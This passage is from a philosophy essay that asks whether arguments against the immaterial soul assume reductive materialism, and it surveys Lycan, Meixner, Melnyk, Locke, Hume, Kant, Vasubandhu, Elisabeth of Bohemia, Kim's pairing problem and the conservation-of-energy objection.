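# Can arguments against the soul take reductive materialism for granted?

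## What the charge says, and what rejecting the soul commits one to

In the dispute between dualists and materialists, a soul is an immaterial thing that thinks and feels, and that is the person or part of the person. Substance dualists hold that people are or have souls in this sense, distinct from their bodies. René Descartes gave the view its best-known modern form in the seventeenth century. Followers of Aristotle use "soul" differently, to mean the form or organisation of a living body, a view called hylomorphism. A soul of that kind is no more a separate thing in the body than a statue's shape is a separate thing in the bronze.

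Many philosophers and scientists reject the soul in Descartes's sense. They cite the dependence of thought on the brain, the success of physics, and the apparent lack of anything for a soul to do. An old complaint against them is that they begin by assuming that the mind is nothing but matter, from which it follows at once that there is no immaterial mind. If the complaint is right, their arguments beg the question, meaning that each rests on a premise that only someone who already accepted the conclusion would accept. The complaint concerns only the support for their conclusion, which could be true even if every argument for it were circular.

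### Who makes the charge

The charge carries most weight when it comes from someone with no wish for souls to exist. In *Giving Dualism Its Due* (2009), William Lycan, a materialist for forty years with no sympathy for any form of dualism, concludes that the arguments for materialism fail, as do the arguments for dualism. The paper grew out of a seminar in which Lycan played a committed dualist as energetically as possible.

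Lycan finds little argument for materialism in the founding works of its modern form. Gilbert Ryle attacked Descartes's picture of a ghost in a machine but never argued for materialism. Ullin Place, who founded the identity theory (the view that sensations are brain processes), tried to fit sensations into a materialist framework without arguing that they had to fit. J.J.C. Smart, writing in 1959, could not believe that physics would explain everything except sensations, and admitted that this was largely "a confession of faith". Lycan shares the feeling but denies that it is an argument. Smart also argued from simplicity, but Lycan thinks that argument fails. The philosopher Tyler Burge has described materialism as an article of faith that grows out of the worship of science. Lycan calls this an overstatement, though he admits in a note that his own faith in materialism rests on science-worship.

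In this verdict, "fail" often means that a committed dualist could reasonably refuse one of the premises. Lycan knows that this is a demanding standard, and remarks in a note that philosophers always hold their opponents to higher standards of argument than they obey themselves. He also doesn't call disbelief in souls unreasonable. He thinks dualism is wildly implausible, and says that a bare appeal to implausibility is not an argument but is not irrational either. His paper therefore supports the claim that materialists have not proved their case, but it is much less clear that it supports the claim that they have no evidence.

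Uwe Meixner's *Physicalism, Dualism, and Intellectual Honesty* (2005) presses the charge from the dualist side. Meixner holds that physicalism goes far beyond what empirical science can support, and that there is no better reason to believe it than to believe dualism. He complains that physicalists often disparage dualism instead of arguing against it, calling it incoherent or anti-scientific without looking at what dualists believe. His main target is the principle that whatever has a physical effect is itself physical. Physicists look for the physical causes of physical events, so far as there are any, and they could carry on as before if some physical event turned out to have a non-physical cause as well, or only a non-physical one. Meixner therefore calls belief in the principle a matter of "metaphysical faith".

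The causal completeness of physics, also called causal closure, often replaces the stronger thesis that Meixner attacks. It is the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, so far as it has a cause at all. Completeness does not exclude souls, because it allows overdetermination. An effect is overdetermined when it has two causes that are each sufficient for it, as when two bullets strike a heart at the same instant. A soul might likewise cause an arm to rise when the brain is already causing it to rise.

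In the strongest form of the charge, the critic grants that physics is complete and asks the opponent of souls what rules out overdetermination. The usual answer is parsimony, the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer a theory that posits fewer things or kinds of thing. But other things are equal only if the mind has no features that the brain lacks, and most people who have felt pain would say that it has some. Those who think it has none seem to have settled the matter already, so the critic concludes that they assume materialism, without stating it, when they judge the two theories to be otherwise equal.

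### What people who deny souls believe

The critic's complaint still has a gap, because "there are no souls" and "the mind is nothing but matter" are different claims.

Physicalists hold that everything is physical, or that the physical wholly determines everything. "Materialism" now usually means the same thing, but the two words have different histories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism*. Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap introduced "physicalism" into philosophy in the 1930s. Many readers take them to have meant a thesis about language, that every statement has the same meaning as some physical statement, whereas materialists had always made a claim about the world. Philosophers have since largely dropped the linguistic thesis, which was the main reason to distinguish the two words.

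Reductive materialism is a stronger view, on which each type of mental state is identical with a type of physical state. Pain, for instance, would be a certain kind of nerve activity. Andrew Melnyk explains in *From Materialism to Physicalism* that most physicalists now think this goes too far, because mental types do not seem to match physical types one to one. Melnyk, himself a physicalist, gives the example of poison. To be poisonous is to have some property or other that sickens any creature that swallows the substance. Cyanide has one such property and strychnine has another, so being poisonous is not the same property as containing cyanide, though nobody thinks a poison needs an extra, non-chemical ingredient. Pain could likewise have one physical basis in people and a different one in octopuses.

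Views of this sort are forms of non-reductive physicalism, which holds that physical states fix mental states but are not identical in type with them. Many philosophers express this fixing as supervenience, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. David Lewis gave the now-standard illustration of a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps. Two pictures with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in their symmetry.

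Meixner uses geometry to prove that supervenience does not amount to identity. The lengths of a triangle's three sides necessarily determine its angles. But a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 has the same angles as one with sides of 6, 8 and 10. Having those angles therefore cannot be the same property as having sides of 3, 4 and 5, since the larger triangle has the angles but not those side lengths. The same goes for every other set of side lengths. Meixner concludes that people who believe only that the mental supervenes on the physical should stop calling themselves physicalists, because that belief is compatible with dualism.

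That conclusion supports the soul less than it may appear to. Meixner uses "dualism" to mean the view that some mental entities are not physical, and property dualists accept this while denying that souls exist. They hold that conscious experience is a non-physical feature of brains or organisms. On many versions of property dualism, laws of nature tie each kind of experience to a kind of brain state, so while those laws hold, experience cannot differ unless the brain does. Property dualists add that these laws might have been different, and that a world physically just like ours might then have contained no experience. Physicalists deny this, and think the physical facts and the laws of physics together settle everything else.

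Melnyk agrees with Meixner that supervenience is too weak to define physicalism, because mental and physical properties could in principle be perfectly correlated even if the mental ones were just as Descartes conceived them. Melnyk instead requires that physical properties realise mental ones, as containing cyanide realises being poisonous. Most of those who prefer to speak of supervenience exclude souls by adding a separate claim, that every object is made up entirely of physical parts.

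People can reject physicalism without believing in souls. Hedda Hassel Mørch lists dualism, idealism and panpsychism as the main non-physicalist theories of consciousness. Panpsychists, who hold that matter at its most basic level has some form of consciousness, don't need souls, and neither do property dualists or many idealists.

| Position | What its holders believe | Souls? | Is every type of mental state a type of physical state? |
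|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive materialism | Pain, belief and the rest are types of physical state | No | Yes |
| Non-reductive physicalism | The physical fixes the mental, but one mental type can have many physical bases | No | No |
| Property dualism | Experience is a non-physical feature of brains or organisms | No | No |
| Neutral monism | Mind and matter both consist of something that is in itself neither | No | No |
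| Idealism, in many forms | Reality is mental throughout, and a person is a series or an aspect of experiences | No | No |
| Buddhist no-self theory | A person is a stream of passing bodily and mental events that has no owner | No | No |
| Substance dualism | An immaterial thing does the thinking | Yes | No |

Some idealists do believe in souls. George Berkeley, in the eighteenth century, thought that only spirits and their ideas existed. The Buddhist case bears most on the charge. Buddhist philosophers argued against a lasting self for many centuries, and most of them believed in rebirth and in mental events that no bodily event could replace. Their arguments, sound or not, did not assume materialism.

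The entailment does hold in the other direction, from reductive materialism to the rejection of the soul. If there were a soul, its thinking would be a mental state and so, according to reductive materialism, a physical state. But only a physical thing can be in a physical state, and the soul is by definition not physical.

Because reductive materialism entails that there are no souls, the claim that there are no souls must be at least as probable as reductive materialism. It may be much more probable, since it would also be true if any of the other soul-denying views in the table were true. In an invented example, a person might give reductive materialism a probability of 15%, non-reductive physicalism 30%, property dualism 20%, the remaining views without souls 15%, and souls 20%. This person thinks reductive materialism is very probably false but is 80% confident that there are no souls.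 If an objection refuted reductive materialism outright and the other views kept their relative probabilities, the person's confidence that there are no souls would fall only to about 76%.

### What "physical" means

All of these definitions depend on the word "physical", which is hard to define. Materialists of earlier centuries could speak of matter, solid stuff that takes up space. Melnyk points out that current physics has no such stuff in it, because fundamental particles, if there are any, have no extension and are not made of anything else. Physicalists also cannot say that everything appears in the theories of physics, because no physical theory contains the term "elephant". They therefore distinguish the narrowly physical, which physics describes, from the broadly physical, which is nothing over and above the narrowly physical. Elephants count as broadly physical because they are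 made up of narrowly physical things.

That leaves the question of which physics to use. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel noticed this difficulty, now called Hempel's dilemma. If "physical" means what today's physics describes, then physicalism is probably false, because past physical theories have often turned out false and today's probably will too. If it means what a finished physics will describe, nobody knows what the physicalist is claiming or whether there is evidence for it, because nobody knows what a finished physics will contain. It might even include souls, which would then be physical.

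Melnyk ties physicalism to today's physics and accepts that physicists' poor record may therefore make it improbable. But that record, Melnyk argues, may not make any competitor more probable, and endorsing a scientific hypothesis only requires thinking it more probable than any rival of comparable ambition. One can do that while thinking it less than 50% probable. Melnyk adds that today's theories have more and better evidence behind them than their predecessors had. This is a fair account of how scientists treat their best theories, but it makes physicalism less useful in arguments against the soul. Someone who thinks "everything is physical" is 30% probable cannot use it as a premise to support a confident conclusion.

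Another common response defines the physical as whatever physics ends up describing, provided that it is not fundamentally mental. On this definition, souls would not count as physical even if a future physics described them, but only because the definition excludes them. Anyone who then argues from "everything is physical" to "there are no souls" has already assumed in the premise that there are no souls.

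The difficulty of defining "physical" also makes "immaterial" hard to define, so believers in souls face it too. But the debate about souls can proceed without a full definition. Both sides agree that neurons, molecules and electric fields are physical and that the soul Descartes described is not. We can weigh the evidence on whether something other than the body's cells and molecules does a person's thinking without knowing what physicists will conclude molecules are ultimately made of.

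### A test for begging the question

Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must reject a premise, so having to do so does not show a fault in the argument. Nor is it enough that a committed dualist would reject a premise, since committed dualists may reject almost anything that leads to a conclusion they dislike, and committed materialists may do the same. A better test is whether someone undecided about materialism would have reason to accept the premise. This person is undecided only about materialism, trusts well-supported physics and medicine as most people do, and knows from their own case what pain and thought are like. The arguer's motives do not matter to the test, because a materialist can offer a premise that everybody has reason to accept.

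Paul Churchland's textbook *Matter and Consciousness* (1984) contains an argument from evolution that fails. For Churchland, what matters most in the theory of evolution is that it makes human beings, with every feature they have, "the wholly physical outcome of a purely physical process". Human nervous systems are more complex than those of other animals, but the difference is one of degree. If humans came about this way, there seems to be neither need nor room for anything non-physical in them.

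The undecided person has excellent reason, from fossils, anatomy and genes, to believe in common descent, inherited variation and natural selection. That evidence bears on bodies and behaviour, but Churchland's premise covers all the features of the species, including the capacity for conscious experience. The undecided person would therefore have to be persuaded that experience is wholly physical before accepting the premise. A property dualist can accept everything in a biology textbook and hold that, as brains evolved, experience came with them by a law of nature. Lycan says the passage "simply and blatantly begs the question", and on this test Lycan is right. The undecided person will accept the narrower premise that human bodies evolved by natural selection, which is what biologists have shown, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

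Other cases are closer. David Lewis and D.M. Armstrong, working independently in the 1960s, argued for the identity of mental states with brain states in two steps:

1. Pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role: tissue damage typically causes it, and it typically causes wincing, crying out and withdrawal.
2. Neuroscientists find that the firing of certain nerve fibres plays that role.

Lewis and Armstrong conclude that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres. They took their first premise, that pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role, to be true by the concept of pain. Lycan says that it "does not formally beg the question, but it comes close". The premise does not mention matter, and an immaterial state could play the role. But once a person agrees that pain is by definition a cause of bodily movements, the physical answer is hard to resist. Someone undecided is likely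 to think that pain is first of all what hurts, and that we have to learn that it tends to make people wince. They would need a separate argument about the concept before they had reason to grant the premise. The argument is therefore incomplete, but not circular like Churchland's.

The test applies to premises, and evidence that makes a conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it needs a further measure. Melnyk says that evidence can support physicalism even if it is consistent with physicalism's rivals. A defendant's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although they are consistent with an innocent defendant having been framed. Melnyk suspects that many philosophers deny that there is any evidence for physicalism because they notice that the alleged evidence is consistent with rival views and mistakenly conclude that it isn't evidence.

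The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on another. Multiplying the odds between the two hypotheses before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. If a guilty defendant's prints would be on the weapon nine times in ten and an innocent one's once in a hundred, the ratio between guilt and innocence is 90. But a skilful frame-up would put the prints there just as reliably as guilt would, so the ratio between guilt and a frame-up is about 1.

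Likewise, a given finding about the brain may count heavily against one kind of soul and hardly at all against another. When the likelihood ratio is near 1, the verdict depends almost entirely on how probable the two hypotheses were beforehand. Melnyk himself claims less support for physicalism about the mind than about the rest of nature. He thinks nobody yet has the kind of evidence for it that we have for physicalism about chemistry and cells. The case for physicalism about the mind rests on correlations between mental and neural states and on the neural causes of behaviour.

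### What philosophers think

If most philosophers accepted reductive materialism, the suspicion that they read it into their arguments about the soul would have some initial plausibility. The best figures come from the 2020 survey of philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, which is the latest it lists. In its *Survey Results*, 1,733 of the 1,785 respondents answered the question "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Of these, 51.9% accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32.1% non-physicalism.

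PhilPapers also asked for a theory of consciousness, and 1,020 people answered. Functionalism received 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, the identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5% and eliminativism, the view that there is strictly no such thing as consciousness, 4.5%. Respondents could endorse more than one answer. Functionalists hold that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is, much as Lewis and Armstrong held about the concept of pain. They are nearly always materialists, but Lycan observes that functionalism does not strictly entail materialism, though he has heard of only one functionalist dualist, Roland Puccetti. The identity theory comes closest to reductive materialism. The percentages for the two questions can't simply be combined, because PhilPapers put the question about mind to everyone but the question about consciousness only to a random sixth of the respondents and those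 who volunteered to answer more.

A majority of this kind can give an outsider some reason to take physicalism seriously, as a majority of doctors gives a patient reason to take a diagnosis seriously. How much reason depends on how well the experts judge and how independently they do so. Here the majority was only 52%, and fewer than a quarter of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey. Theists were also much more likely than atheists to reject physicalism (the correlation between theism and physicalism was −0.52), so some respondents may have settled both questions together.

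The figures cannot be used to answer the charge. The critic says that philosophers came to physicalism by assuming it, and the survey recorded what they believe but not how they came to believe it. To argue that there are no souls because most philosophers are physicalists would rely on the judgment that the critic questions. The survey also did not ask about souls. Its "dualism" option did not separate substance dualists from property dualists, so the 22% who chose it include an unknown number who think that there are no souls.

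## Arguments against the soul that assume nothing about matter

Several of the best-known objections to the soul contain no premise about matter, and some of the people who raised them believed in souls. John Locke thought that an immaterial substance probably does our thinking. Immanuel Kant held that morality requires us to postulate an immortal soul. Elisabeth of Bohemia, on one reading of her letters, thought soul and body were separate things. Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher of the fourth or fifth century, did reject the soul, but he was not a materialist.

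The arguments also differ in how much they would show if they succeeded. An argument might show that there is no soul, or only that nobody could know of one, or only that having the same soul would not give people what they hope for, such as surviving death as themselves.

### Souls and the identity of persons

Many believers value the soul because they think it keeps someone the same person through sleep, old age and perhaps death. Locke discussed what makes someone the same person over time in a chapter added to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694). He defined a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". He thought it does this by consciousness, so a person's identity extends as far back as their consciousness of past thoughts and actions. To be conscious of a past action, in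 Locke's sense, is roughly to remember it from the inside, as one's own.

In that chapter, *Of Identity and Diversity*, Locke imagines someone who has the soul of Nestor, the old king in Homer's story of Troy, but no consciousness of anything Nestor did. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A soul could lose all consciousness of one life and then live another.
2. The person living the later life would not be the person who lived the earlier one, and could not justly be punished for what that person did.
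3. So having the same soul is not enough to make someone the same person.

Locke also thought a person could remain the same without keeping the same soul. If one consciousness passed through several substances, it would still be one person, just as a man who changes his coat is still one man. He applied the same reasoning to the body. If someone's little finger were cut off and their consciousness went with it, the finger would be the person and the rest of the body would not.

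Locke's conclusion allows souls to exist but denies them their main role, which is to make someone the same person over time. It does not help materialists. Locke remarks that it does not matter whether the substance is spiritual or material, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some issues in Locke's Philosophy of Mind*, he held that for all we know God could as easily make suitably arranged matter think as add thought to an immaterial substance. If Locke is right about Nestor, having the same brain would not be enough to make someone the same person either.

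A believer in souls can reject the second premise. Perhaps someone with Nestor's soul is Nestor but has forgotten everything. In "Of personal identity", a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume points out that hardly anyone remembers what they were thinking on the 11th of March 1719, yet nobody concludes that they were a different person then. He infers that we mostly discover our identity through memory, which does little to produce it. Joseph Butler had already objected in 1736 that being conscious of an action as my own presupposes that I did it, so this consciousness cannot be what makes the action mine.

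Followers of Locke can answer that a chain of overlapping memories and their effects connects a person to a forgotten day in 1719. No such chain leads back to Nestor, so his case differs from ordinary forgetting, and the undecided person described earlier may well agree with Locke about it. But a judgment about an imaginary case is weak evidence about what persons are, and a committed believer in reincarnation will not share Locke's.

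A more recent version adds moral judgment to the case. Notre Dame's lecture slides *Immaterial Souls* describe Ferdinand, who used to steal cash from your wallet until an accident wiped out his memories and made him generous. You would not blame the new Ferdinand for the old one's thefts, and the lecturer suggests that they must therefore be different people, even though they could have the same soul. The inference from blame to identity is weak, because nobody blames an adult for what they did at the age of two, yet the adult is the person who did it. The lecturer also notes that Ferdinand keeps his body, so the story counts equally against the view that a person is a body.

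Even if these replies succeed, a more modest conclusion holds. Suppose that having Nestor's soul does make someone Nestor. Most people who hope to live on would still find little comfort in a future life with none of their memories, attachments or character. The soul might then determine identity without preserving what they cared about, a possibility that Derek Parfit later made central to his ethics.

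Some of Kant's predecessors had argued that because I am conscious of being the same at different times, I must be one lasting substance. In the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant called this inference the Third Paralogism, a paralogism being an argument that looks valid but is not. When an elastic ball strikes a stationary ball of the same size head-on, the first stops and the second moves off with all its motion. Kant imagined a series of thinking substances passing on their mental states in the same way, each giving the next its own thoughts and those it had received, together with its consciousness of them. The last substance would be conscious of all the earlier states as its own, and its life would seem from the inside exactly like the life of one lasting soul, although no substance had lasted.

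Kant shows that the felt continuity of a life does not prove that one soul lives it. His argument is about knowledge, so it leaves open whether such a soul exists. He thought that materialism could not explain the thinking subject either.

A believer in the soul can grant that the series of substances is possible and still think it unlikely, because one soul explains the same experience more simply. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on parsimony, a principle dualists distrust when materialists use it against the soul.

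Others have tried to get a stronger conclusion from a similar thought. The Notre Dame lecturer sets out an argument about a roommate:

1. If there are souls, your roommate's soul could have been replaced last night by another with the same apparent memories and personality.
2. You have no evidence that rules this out.
3. If you have no evidence that rules something out, you should not believe that it did not happen.
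4. So if there are souls, you should not believe that your roommate is the same person as yesterday.
5. But you should believe it, so there are no souls.

The third step is the problem. You also have no evidence to rule out that someone replaced your roommate's body last night with a perfect physical duplicate, memories and all. By the same rule, if people are bodies, you should not believe that this is the same roommate. The rule is bad because it would refute almost any account of what people are. Believers in souls can say we are entitled to assume that things last unless something suggests otherwise, as everyone else must say about bodies.

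### The search for an owner

Kant denied only that self-consciousness proves the soul. Hume, writing some forty years earlier, denied that a soul or lasting self appears in consciousness at all. His opponents were philosophers who believed that we are aware of such a self at every moment, so directly that proof is unnecessary. He offered an argument about where the idea could come from:

1. Every genuine idea derives from some impression, that is, from a sensation, passion or feeling.
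2. The idea of a self that stays the same throughout life would need an impression that stays the same throughout life.
3. Pains, pleasures, passions and sensations succeed one another, and none of them lasts in this way.
4. So nobody has a genuine idea of such a self.

Hume also reported that when he looked for a self, he found only perceptions. "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception," he wrote. He concluded that people are constantly changing bundles of perceptions, and that they believe in something more because the mind moves easily along a series of related things and mistakes the series for one thing. Parishioners whose brick church has fallen down will call its stone replacement the same church, although both the materials and the design have changed. Hume thought that in our own case we go further and invent a soul to hide the changes.

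Hume's failure to find a soul by introspection does not favour materialism. He found no neurons either, so if absence from introspection showed that something did not exist or did not think, it would count against the brain as well. Finding only perceptions is about as probable if an unobservable soul has them as it is if a brain does, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Hume's result does count against the soul his opponents believed in, which they claimed to observe constantly. It therefore removes one reason for believing in souls but gives very little reason to think there are none.

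Hume needs another premise to reach that stronger conclusion, that perceptions can exist separately and need nothing to support them. If he is right, perceptions need no owner. But few people can make sense of a pain that nobody feels, and a dualist will add that Hume's own report that he stumbles on perceptions suggests there is someone who finds them. Hume partly anticipated this. He allowed that another person might perceive something simple and continuous in himself, though he was certain that he had no such thing. His tone is ironic, but the concession is right because his argument depends on one man's observation. In an appendix of 1740 he admitted that he could not explain what unites separate perceptions in one mind.

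Vasubandhu's case is more complete, because he also considered whether we might infer a self that we cannot perceive. He set it out in the last chapter of his commentary on his *Treasury of Abhidharma*, an encyclopedia of Buddhist theory:

1. Apart from scripture, we know that things exist by perceiving them or by sound inference.
2. We perceive the objects of the senses and our own mental events.
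3. We infer the senses themselves. When an object, light and attention are all present, a sighted person sees and a blind person does not, so seeing must depend on something further that the blind person lacks.
4. Neither perception nor an inference of this kind reveals a self.
5. So there is no self beyond the stream of bodily and mental events.

Vasubandhu's Hindu opponents, of the Nyāya and Vaiśeṣika schools, thought that they did have such an inference. If nothing in a person lasts, they asked, who remembers? Vasubandhu answered that an experience leaves a trace in the stream, and that the trace later gives rise to a memory, much as a seed gives rise to fruit by way of a sprout, a stem and a flower. One person does not remember what another saw, because no such causal series connects them. Vasubandhu also argued that a self that never changes cannot explain why a particular thought occurs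 at one time and not another. If changing conditions explain it, the self is unnecessary, like a quack's spell muttered over a medicine that would have worked without it.

Step 5 follows only if a self would have left some sign of itself, and the schools disputed whether it does. Nyāya philosophers pointed out that I can see a cup, touch it, and know that I am touching what I saw, which seems to require one thing that does both. A causal series explains fairly well how a later event can draw on an earlier one, but it is harder to see how a series explains the unity of seeing and hearing at a single moment, and dualists still raise this objection. The objection about changelessness also applies more to the eternal self of Vasubandhu's opponents than to Descartes's soul, which doubts at one moment and wills at the next.

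The comparison with the quack's spell can apply to any soul if something else already accounts for our thoughts. Vasubandhu explained them by earlier mental and bodily events. Materialists make a similar argument about brain events, and both conclusions depend on how much weight simplicity deserves. Vasubandhu was far from being a materialist. He believed that some beings live without bodies, and tradition also credits him with the *Twenty Verses*, which argues that there are no material objects outside the mind.

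### How a soul could move a body

Even if we cannot find a soul by looking inward, we might still detect it by what it does. When people decide to raise an arm, it goes up, so if souls make decisions, they must somehow move bodies. In a May 1643 letter, published in the *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth*, Elisabeth asked Descartes how this was possible.

Elisabeth of Bohemia reasoned that how a thing moves depends on the push it receives, the manner of the push, or the surface and shape of what pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and having a surface requires taking up space, or extension. Descartes had described the soul as a thing that only thinks and has no extension, so it was hard to see how it could move the "spirits", the fine matter that physiologists of the time thought flowed through the nerves to the muscles.

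Descartes replied that it is a mistake to think of the soul's power over the body as like one body pushing another, and that we have a separate, basic notion of the union of soul and body. He compared this power to weight. People used to think that a stone's weight was distinct from the stone and carried it downwards, and they could easily conceive of this without imagining one surface pressing on another. Descartes thought this theory of weight was false, but he believed people could hold it so easily only because they already had a notion meant for the soul.

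Elisabeth answered that if weight does not really work that way, its example gives more reason to doubt that immaterial things move bodies than to believe it. She would find it easier to grant matter and extension to the soul. In June Descartes told her that she was free to do so, since this was just what it was to think of the soul as united with the body. He added that we learn of the union from ordinary life, not from metaphysics, and that the mind cannot clearly conceive the union and the distinctness of soul and body at the same time, because it would have to think of them as both one thing and two. She wrote back that her senses showed her that the soul moves the body, but not how. She suggested that the soul may have properties unknown to us and be extended after all. No reply to that letter has survived.

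Many philosophers treat this exchange as the beginning of the case against souls, but Stencil (2023), in *Elisabeth of Bohemia on the Soul*, argues that Elisabeth never doubted that soul and body are distinct things that could exist apart. On this reading, she objected to Descartes's account of what the soul is like. Her first letter supports this, because in it she asks for a better definition of the soul, one that identifies what it is apart from its thinking, rather than a theory of causation. She mentions unborn children and people in deep faints, who seem to have souls but no thoughts. Other scholars have read her as a materialist or something close to it. Either way, her argument is aimed at an unextended soul, and a believer can escape it by holding that the soul is extended.

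The textbook version is more ambitious. If there are immaterial souls, they interact with bodies; immaterial things cannot interact with bodies; so there are no immaterial souls. Some dualists reject the first premise. Leibniz, for example, thought that soul and body run in step, like two well-made clocks, without interacting. Elisabeth supported the second premise with the physics of her day, on which bodies move only when other bodies push them. Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, dropped this rule, so an undecided person today has no reason to accept that all motion needs contact. The argument has a false premise, but it does not beg the question, because the rule about contact was a view about motion in general that Descartes himself largely shared.

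The remaining objection is that nobody can describe how a soul would move a body. Lycan considers this the most damaging objection to dualism, but far from fatal. He points out that nobody has believed that minds move bodies the way billiard balls move each other. The difficulty is that we have no good model of any other way, which he blames partly on the lack of an agreed theory of causation. According to David Lewis's theory, for example, one event causes another, roughly, if the second would not have happened without the first. That theory allows an arm's rising to depend in this way on an event in an immaterial soul. Lycan adds that physical causation is only probabilistic and that microphysics keeps getting more bizarre, so we cannot rule out finding a model.

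This is a good reply to anyone who says that interaction is impossible. It does less to show that interaction is plausible, because a theory of causation that permits souls to act gives no reason to think they do. It does answer the unfair demand that dualists supply a mechanism. Physicists state how strongly masses attract each other, and at some point they have no further mechanism to offer either, so a dualist may be entitled to state a basic law connecting souls and brains without explaining it further.

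The Notre Dame slides contain an answer to that move. A law of the form "if a brain is in state P, its soul has a reddish sensation" would look nothing like the basic laws of physics. State P would be a very complex condition of a visual cortex with more than 100 million neurons, whereas Newton's second law relates only force, mass and acceleration. People can also distinguish about ten million colours, so there might have to be ten million such laws for colour alone, and more for tastes, itches and pains. Dualists may hope to derive all of these from a few simple laws, but nobody has done so. Property dualists need laws of this kind too, so the objection, if it works, favours physicalism over every kind of dualism and gives no special reason to reject souls. Its force also depends on a preference for simple laws.

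### Which soul goes with which body

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim sharpened Elisabeth's worry with an idea he credited to John Foster, who had raised it in 1968. In Kim's example, as Spackman (2013) retells it, two guns fire at the same moment and two people fall dead, each killed by a different bullet. The guns' positions, their aim and the bullets' paths settle which bullet killed which person. Now suppose that two souls make the same decision at the same moment, and two arms go up. If souls are outside space, neither soul is nearer to either body or pointed at it, so nothing seems to determine which soul moved which arm.

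Shiller, in *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?*, reconstructs the argument in steps like these:

1. If two things differ in what they have the power to affect, they must also differ in some other way, either in themselves or in how they are related to the things they affect.
2. If souls act on bodies, two souls exactly alike in themselves could control two different but exactly similar brains. This would happen if there were a perfect duplicate of you on a distant planet.
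3. Souls outside space have no relation to brains that could account for the difference.
4. So souls outside space do not act on bodies.

None of these premises is about what minds are made of. Shiller prefers a cautious version of the first, on which unexplained differences in causal power are possible but make a theory less plausible. The undecided person can accept at least that version. The loss of plausibility could be large, since there are billions of human minds and, by Shiller's count, trillions of vertebrate minds.

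Lycan's simple solution is to give souls locations. Descartes had his own reasons for putting the soul outside space, but later dualists need not share them. They can say that the soul is where it feels as if it is, in the head behind the eyes. Lycan answers the objection that the head is already full by saying that only physical things keep each other out of a place, and that heads are mostly empty space anyway. Newton also expected minds to have a place, because he held that whatever is neither everywhere nor somewhere does not exist. Locating the soul also removes a conflict with relativity, which treats time as one dimension of spacetime and so makes it hard to see how anything could be in time but not in space.

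Kim resisted this move by asking where exactly the soul would be, what would happen if two souls occupied one brain, and why a thing with a location should not count as physical. Shiller replies, fairly, that difficult questions are not an argument, and that taking up space should not define the physical. A thing that thinks, has a position, and is made of no particles or fields would still be the kind of soul that materialists deny.

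Andrew Bailey, Joshua Rasmussen and Luke Van Horn agree that souls might be in space, but they also reject Kim's requirement that causes be spatially related to their effects. According to Biola University's *Why Does My Soul Act on My Particular Body?*, an essay by a defender of the soul, they point out that this requirement would rule out any cause for the singularity with which the universe begins in the standard Big Bang model. Many people think the singularity had no cause, but examples about guns would be an odd basis for that conclusion. So the requirement is a substantial claim, and Kim needs more than familiar cases to support it.

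The same essay includes the philosopher Gregory Ganssle's suggestion about how a cause might be paired with its effect without spatial relations. When God wills that the Red Sea part, the content of that act of will determines which sea parts. This may work for an all-powerful being, but it does not transfer easily to human souls. If I will your arm to rise, it does not move, so something other than the content of my will must determine which body I can move.

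Some dualists say it is a basic fact, with no further explanation, that this soul moves this body. Shiller allows that this is possible but thinks it leaves a regularity unexplained. If there is no reason why my soul moves my body, there is no reason why it should move the same body tomorrow. A better proposal is that each brain produces its own soul, with properties that fit only that brain. This would explain the pairing and why it lasts. It would also mean that a soul needs a brain to come into existence, which some religious believers would not welcome.

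Shiller thinks that these replies help explain how a soul could be paired with a brain, but not how it could be paired with the right neurons. To pick up a cup of tea, a soul would have to excite some of the brain's billions of neurons and leave the others alone. Neurons that control the hand have no systematic intrinsic differences from neurons that control the foot. They differ mainly in what they connect to, and the neurons involved in a given action are scattered. A soul that acted on neurons by being in the same place as them would therefore need an extremely contorted shape that changed from moment to moment with its decisions. If the links between souls and neurons were basic facts instead, there would have to be many thousands of them.

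Shiller concludes that souls that act on brains are implausible, not that they cannot exist. A dualist might respond that the soul influences a few places in the brain and leaves the details to ordinary neural machinery. Shiller answers that even a general instruction to lift a cup would need a complicated pattern of firing in many neurons. Shiller's argument counts against the soul without assuming materialism, though it draws on ordinary neuroscience. It raises a similar problem for property dualists who think that experiences cause behaviour. A pain that belongs to a brain is already tied to the right brain, but it would still have to affect the right neurons. People who think that experience has no effects avoid the difficulty, whether or not they believe in souls.

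The pairing problem may not be peculiar to immaterial things. Brenner, in *Arguments against Substance Dualism, Part 2* (2024), argues that the view that a person is a physical thing made of many parts faces a parallel problem, so the objection is indecisive at best. Bradford Saad, in *Interactionism, haecceities, and the pairing argument* (2017), thinks that Kim's argument fails, but that exactly where it fails depends on hard questions about the nature of objects. One of these is whether a thing has a "haecceity", a property of being that very thing, in addition to any qualities it could share with a duplicate. If souls have haecceities, two souls that are otherwise exactly alike still differ, and that difference might help explain why each moves only its own body.

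## Conservation of energy

Even if a soul were matched to the right body and neurons, it would still have to make something in the brain move. Changing how things move usually changes their energy, and schoolchildren learn that energy cannot be created or destroyed. Many philosophers have thought that this alone, without any study of the brain, refutes interactionism, the view that non-physical minds and bodies act on each other.

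Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, traces the objection to Leibniz in the 1690s. In Descartes's physics, the total of each body's size multiplied by its speed stays constant, regardless of direction. A soul could therefore change the direction in which matter in the brain moves without changing the total. Leibniz pointed out that the quantity that is actually conserved, now called momentum, includes direction, so changing the direction changes it too. He wrote that a soul could not act on a body "without a complete derangement of the laws of Nature".

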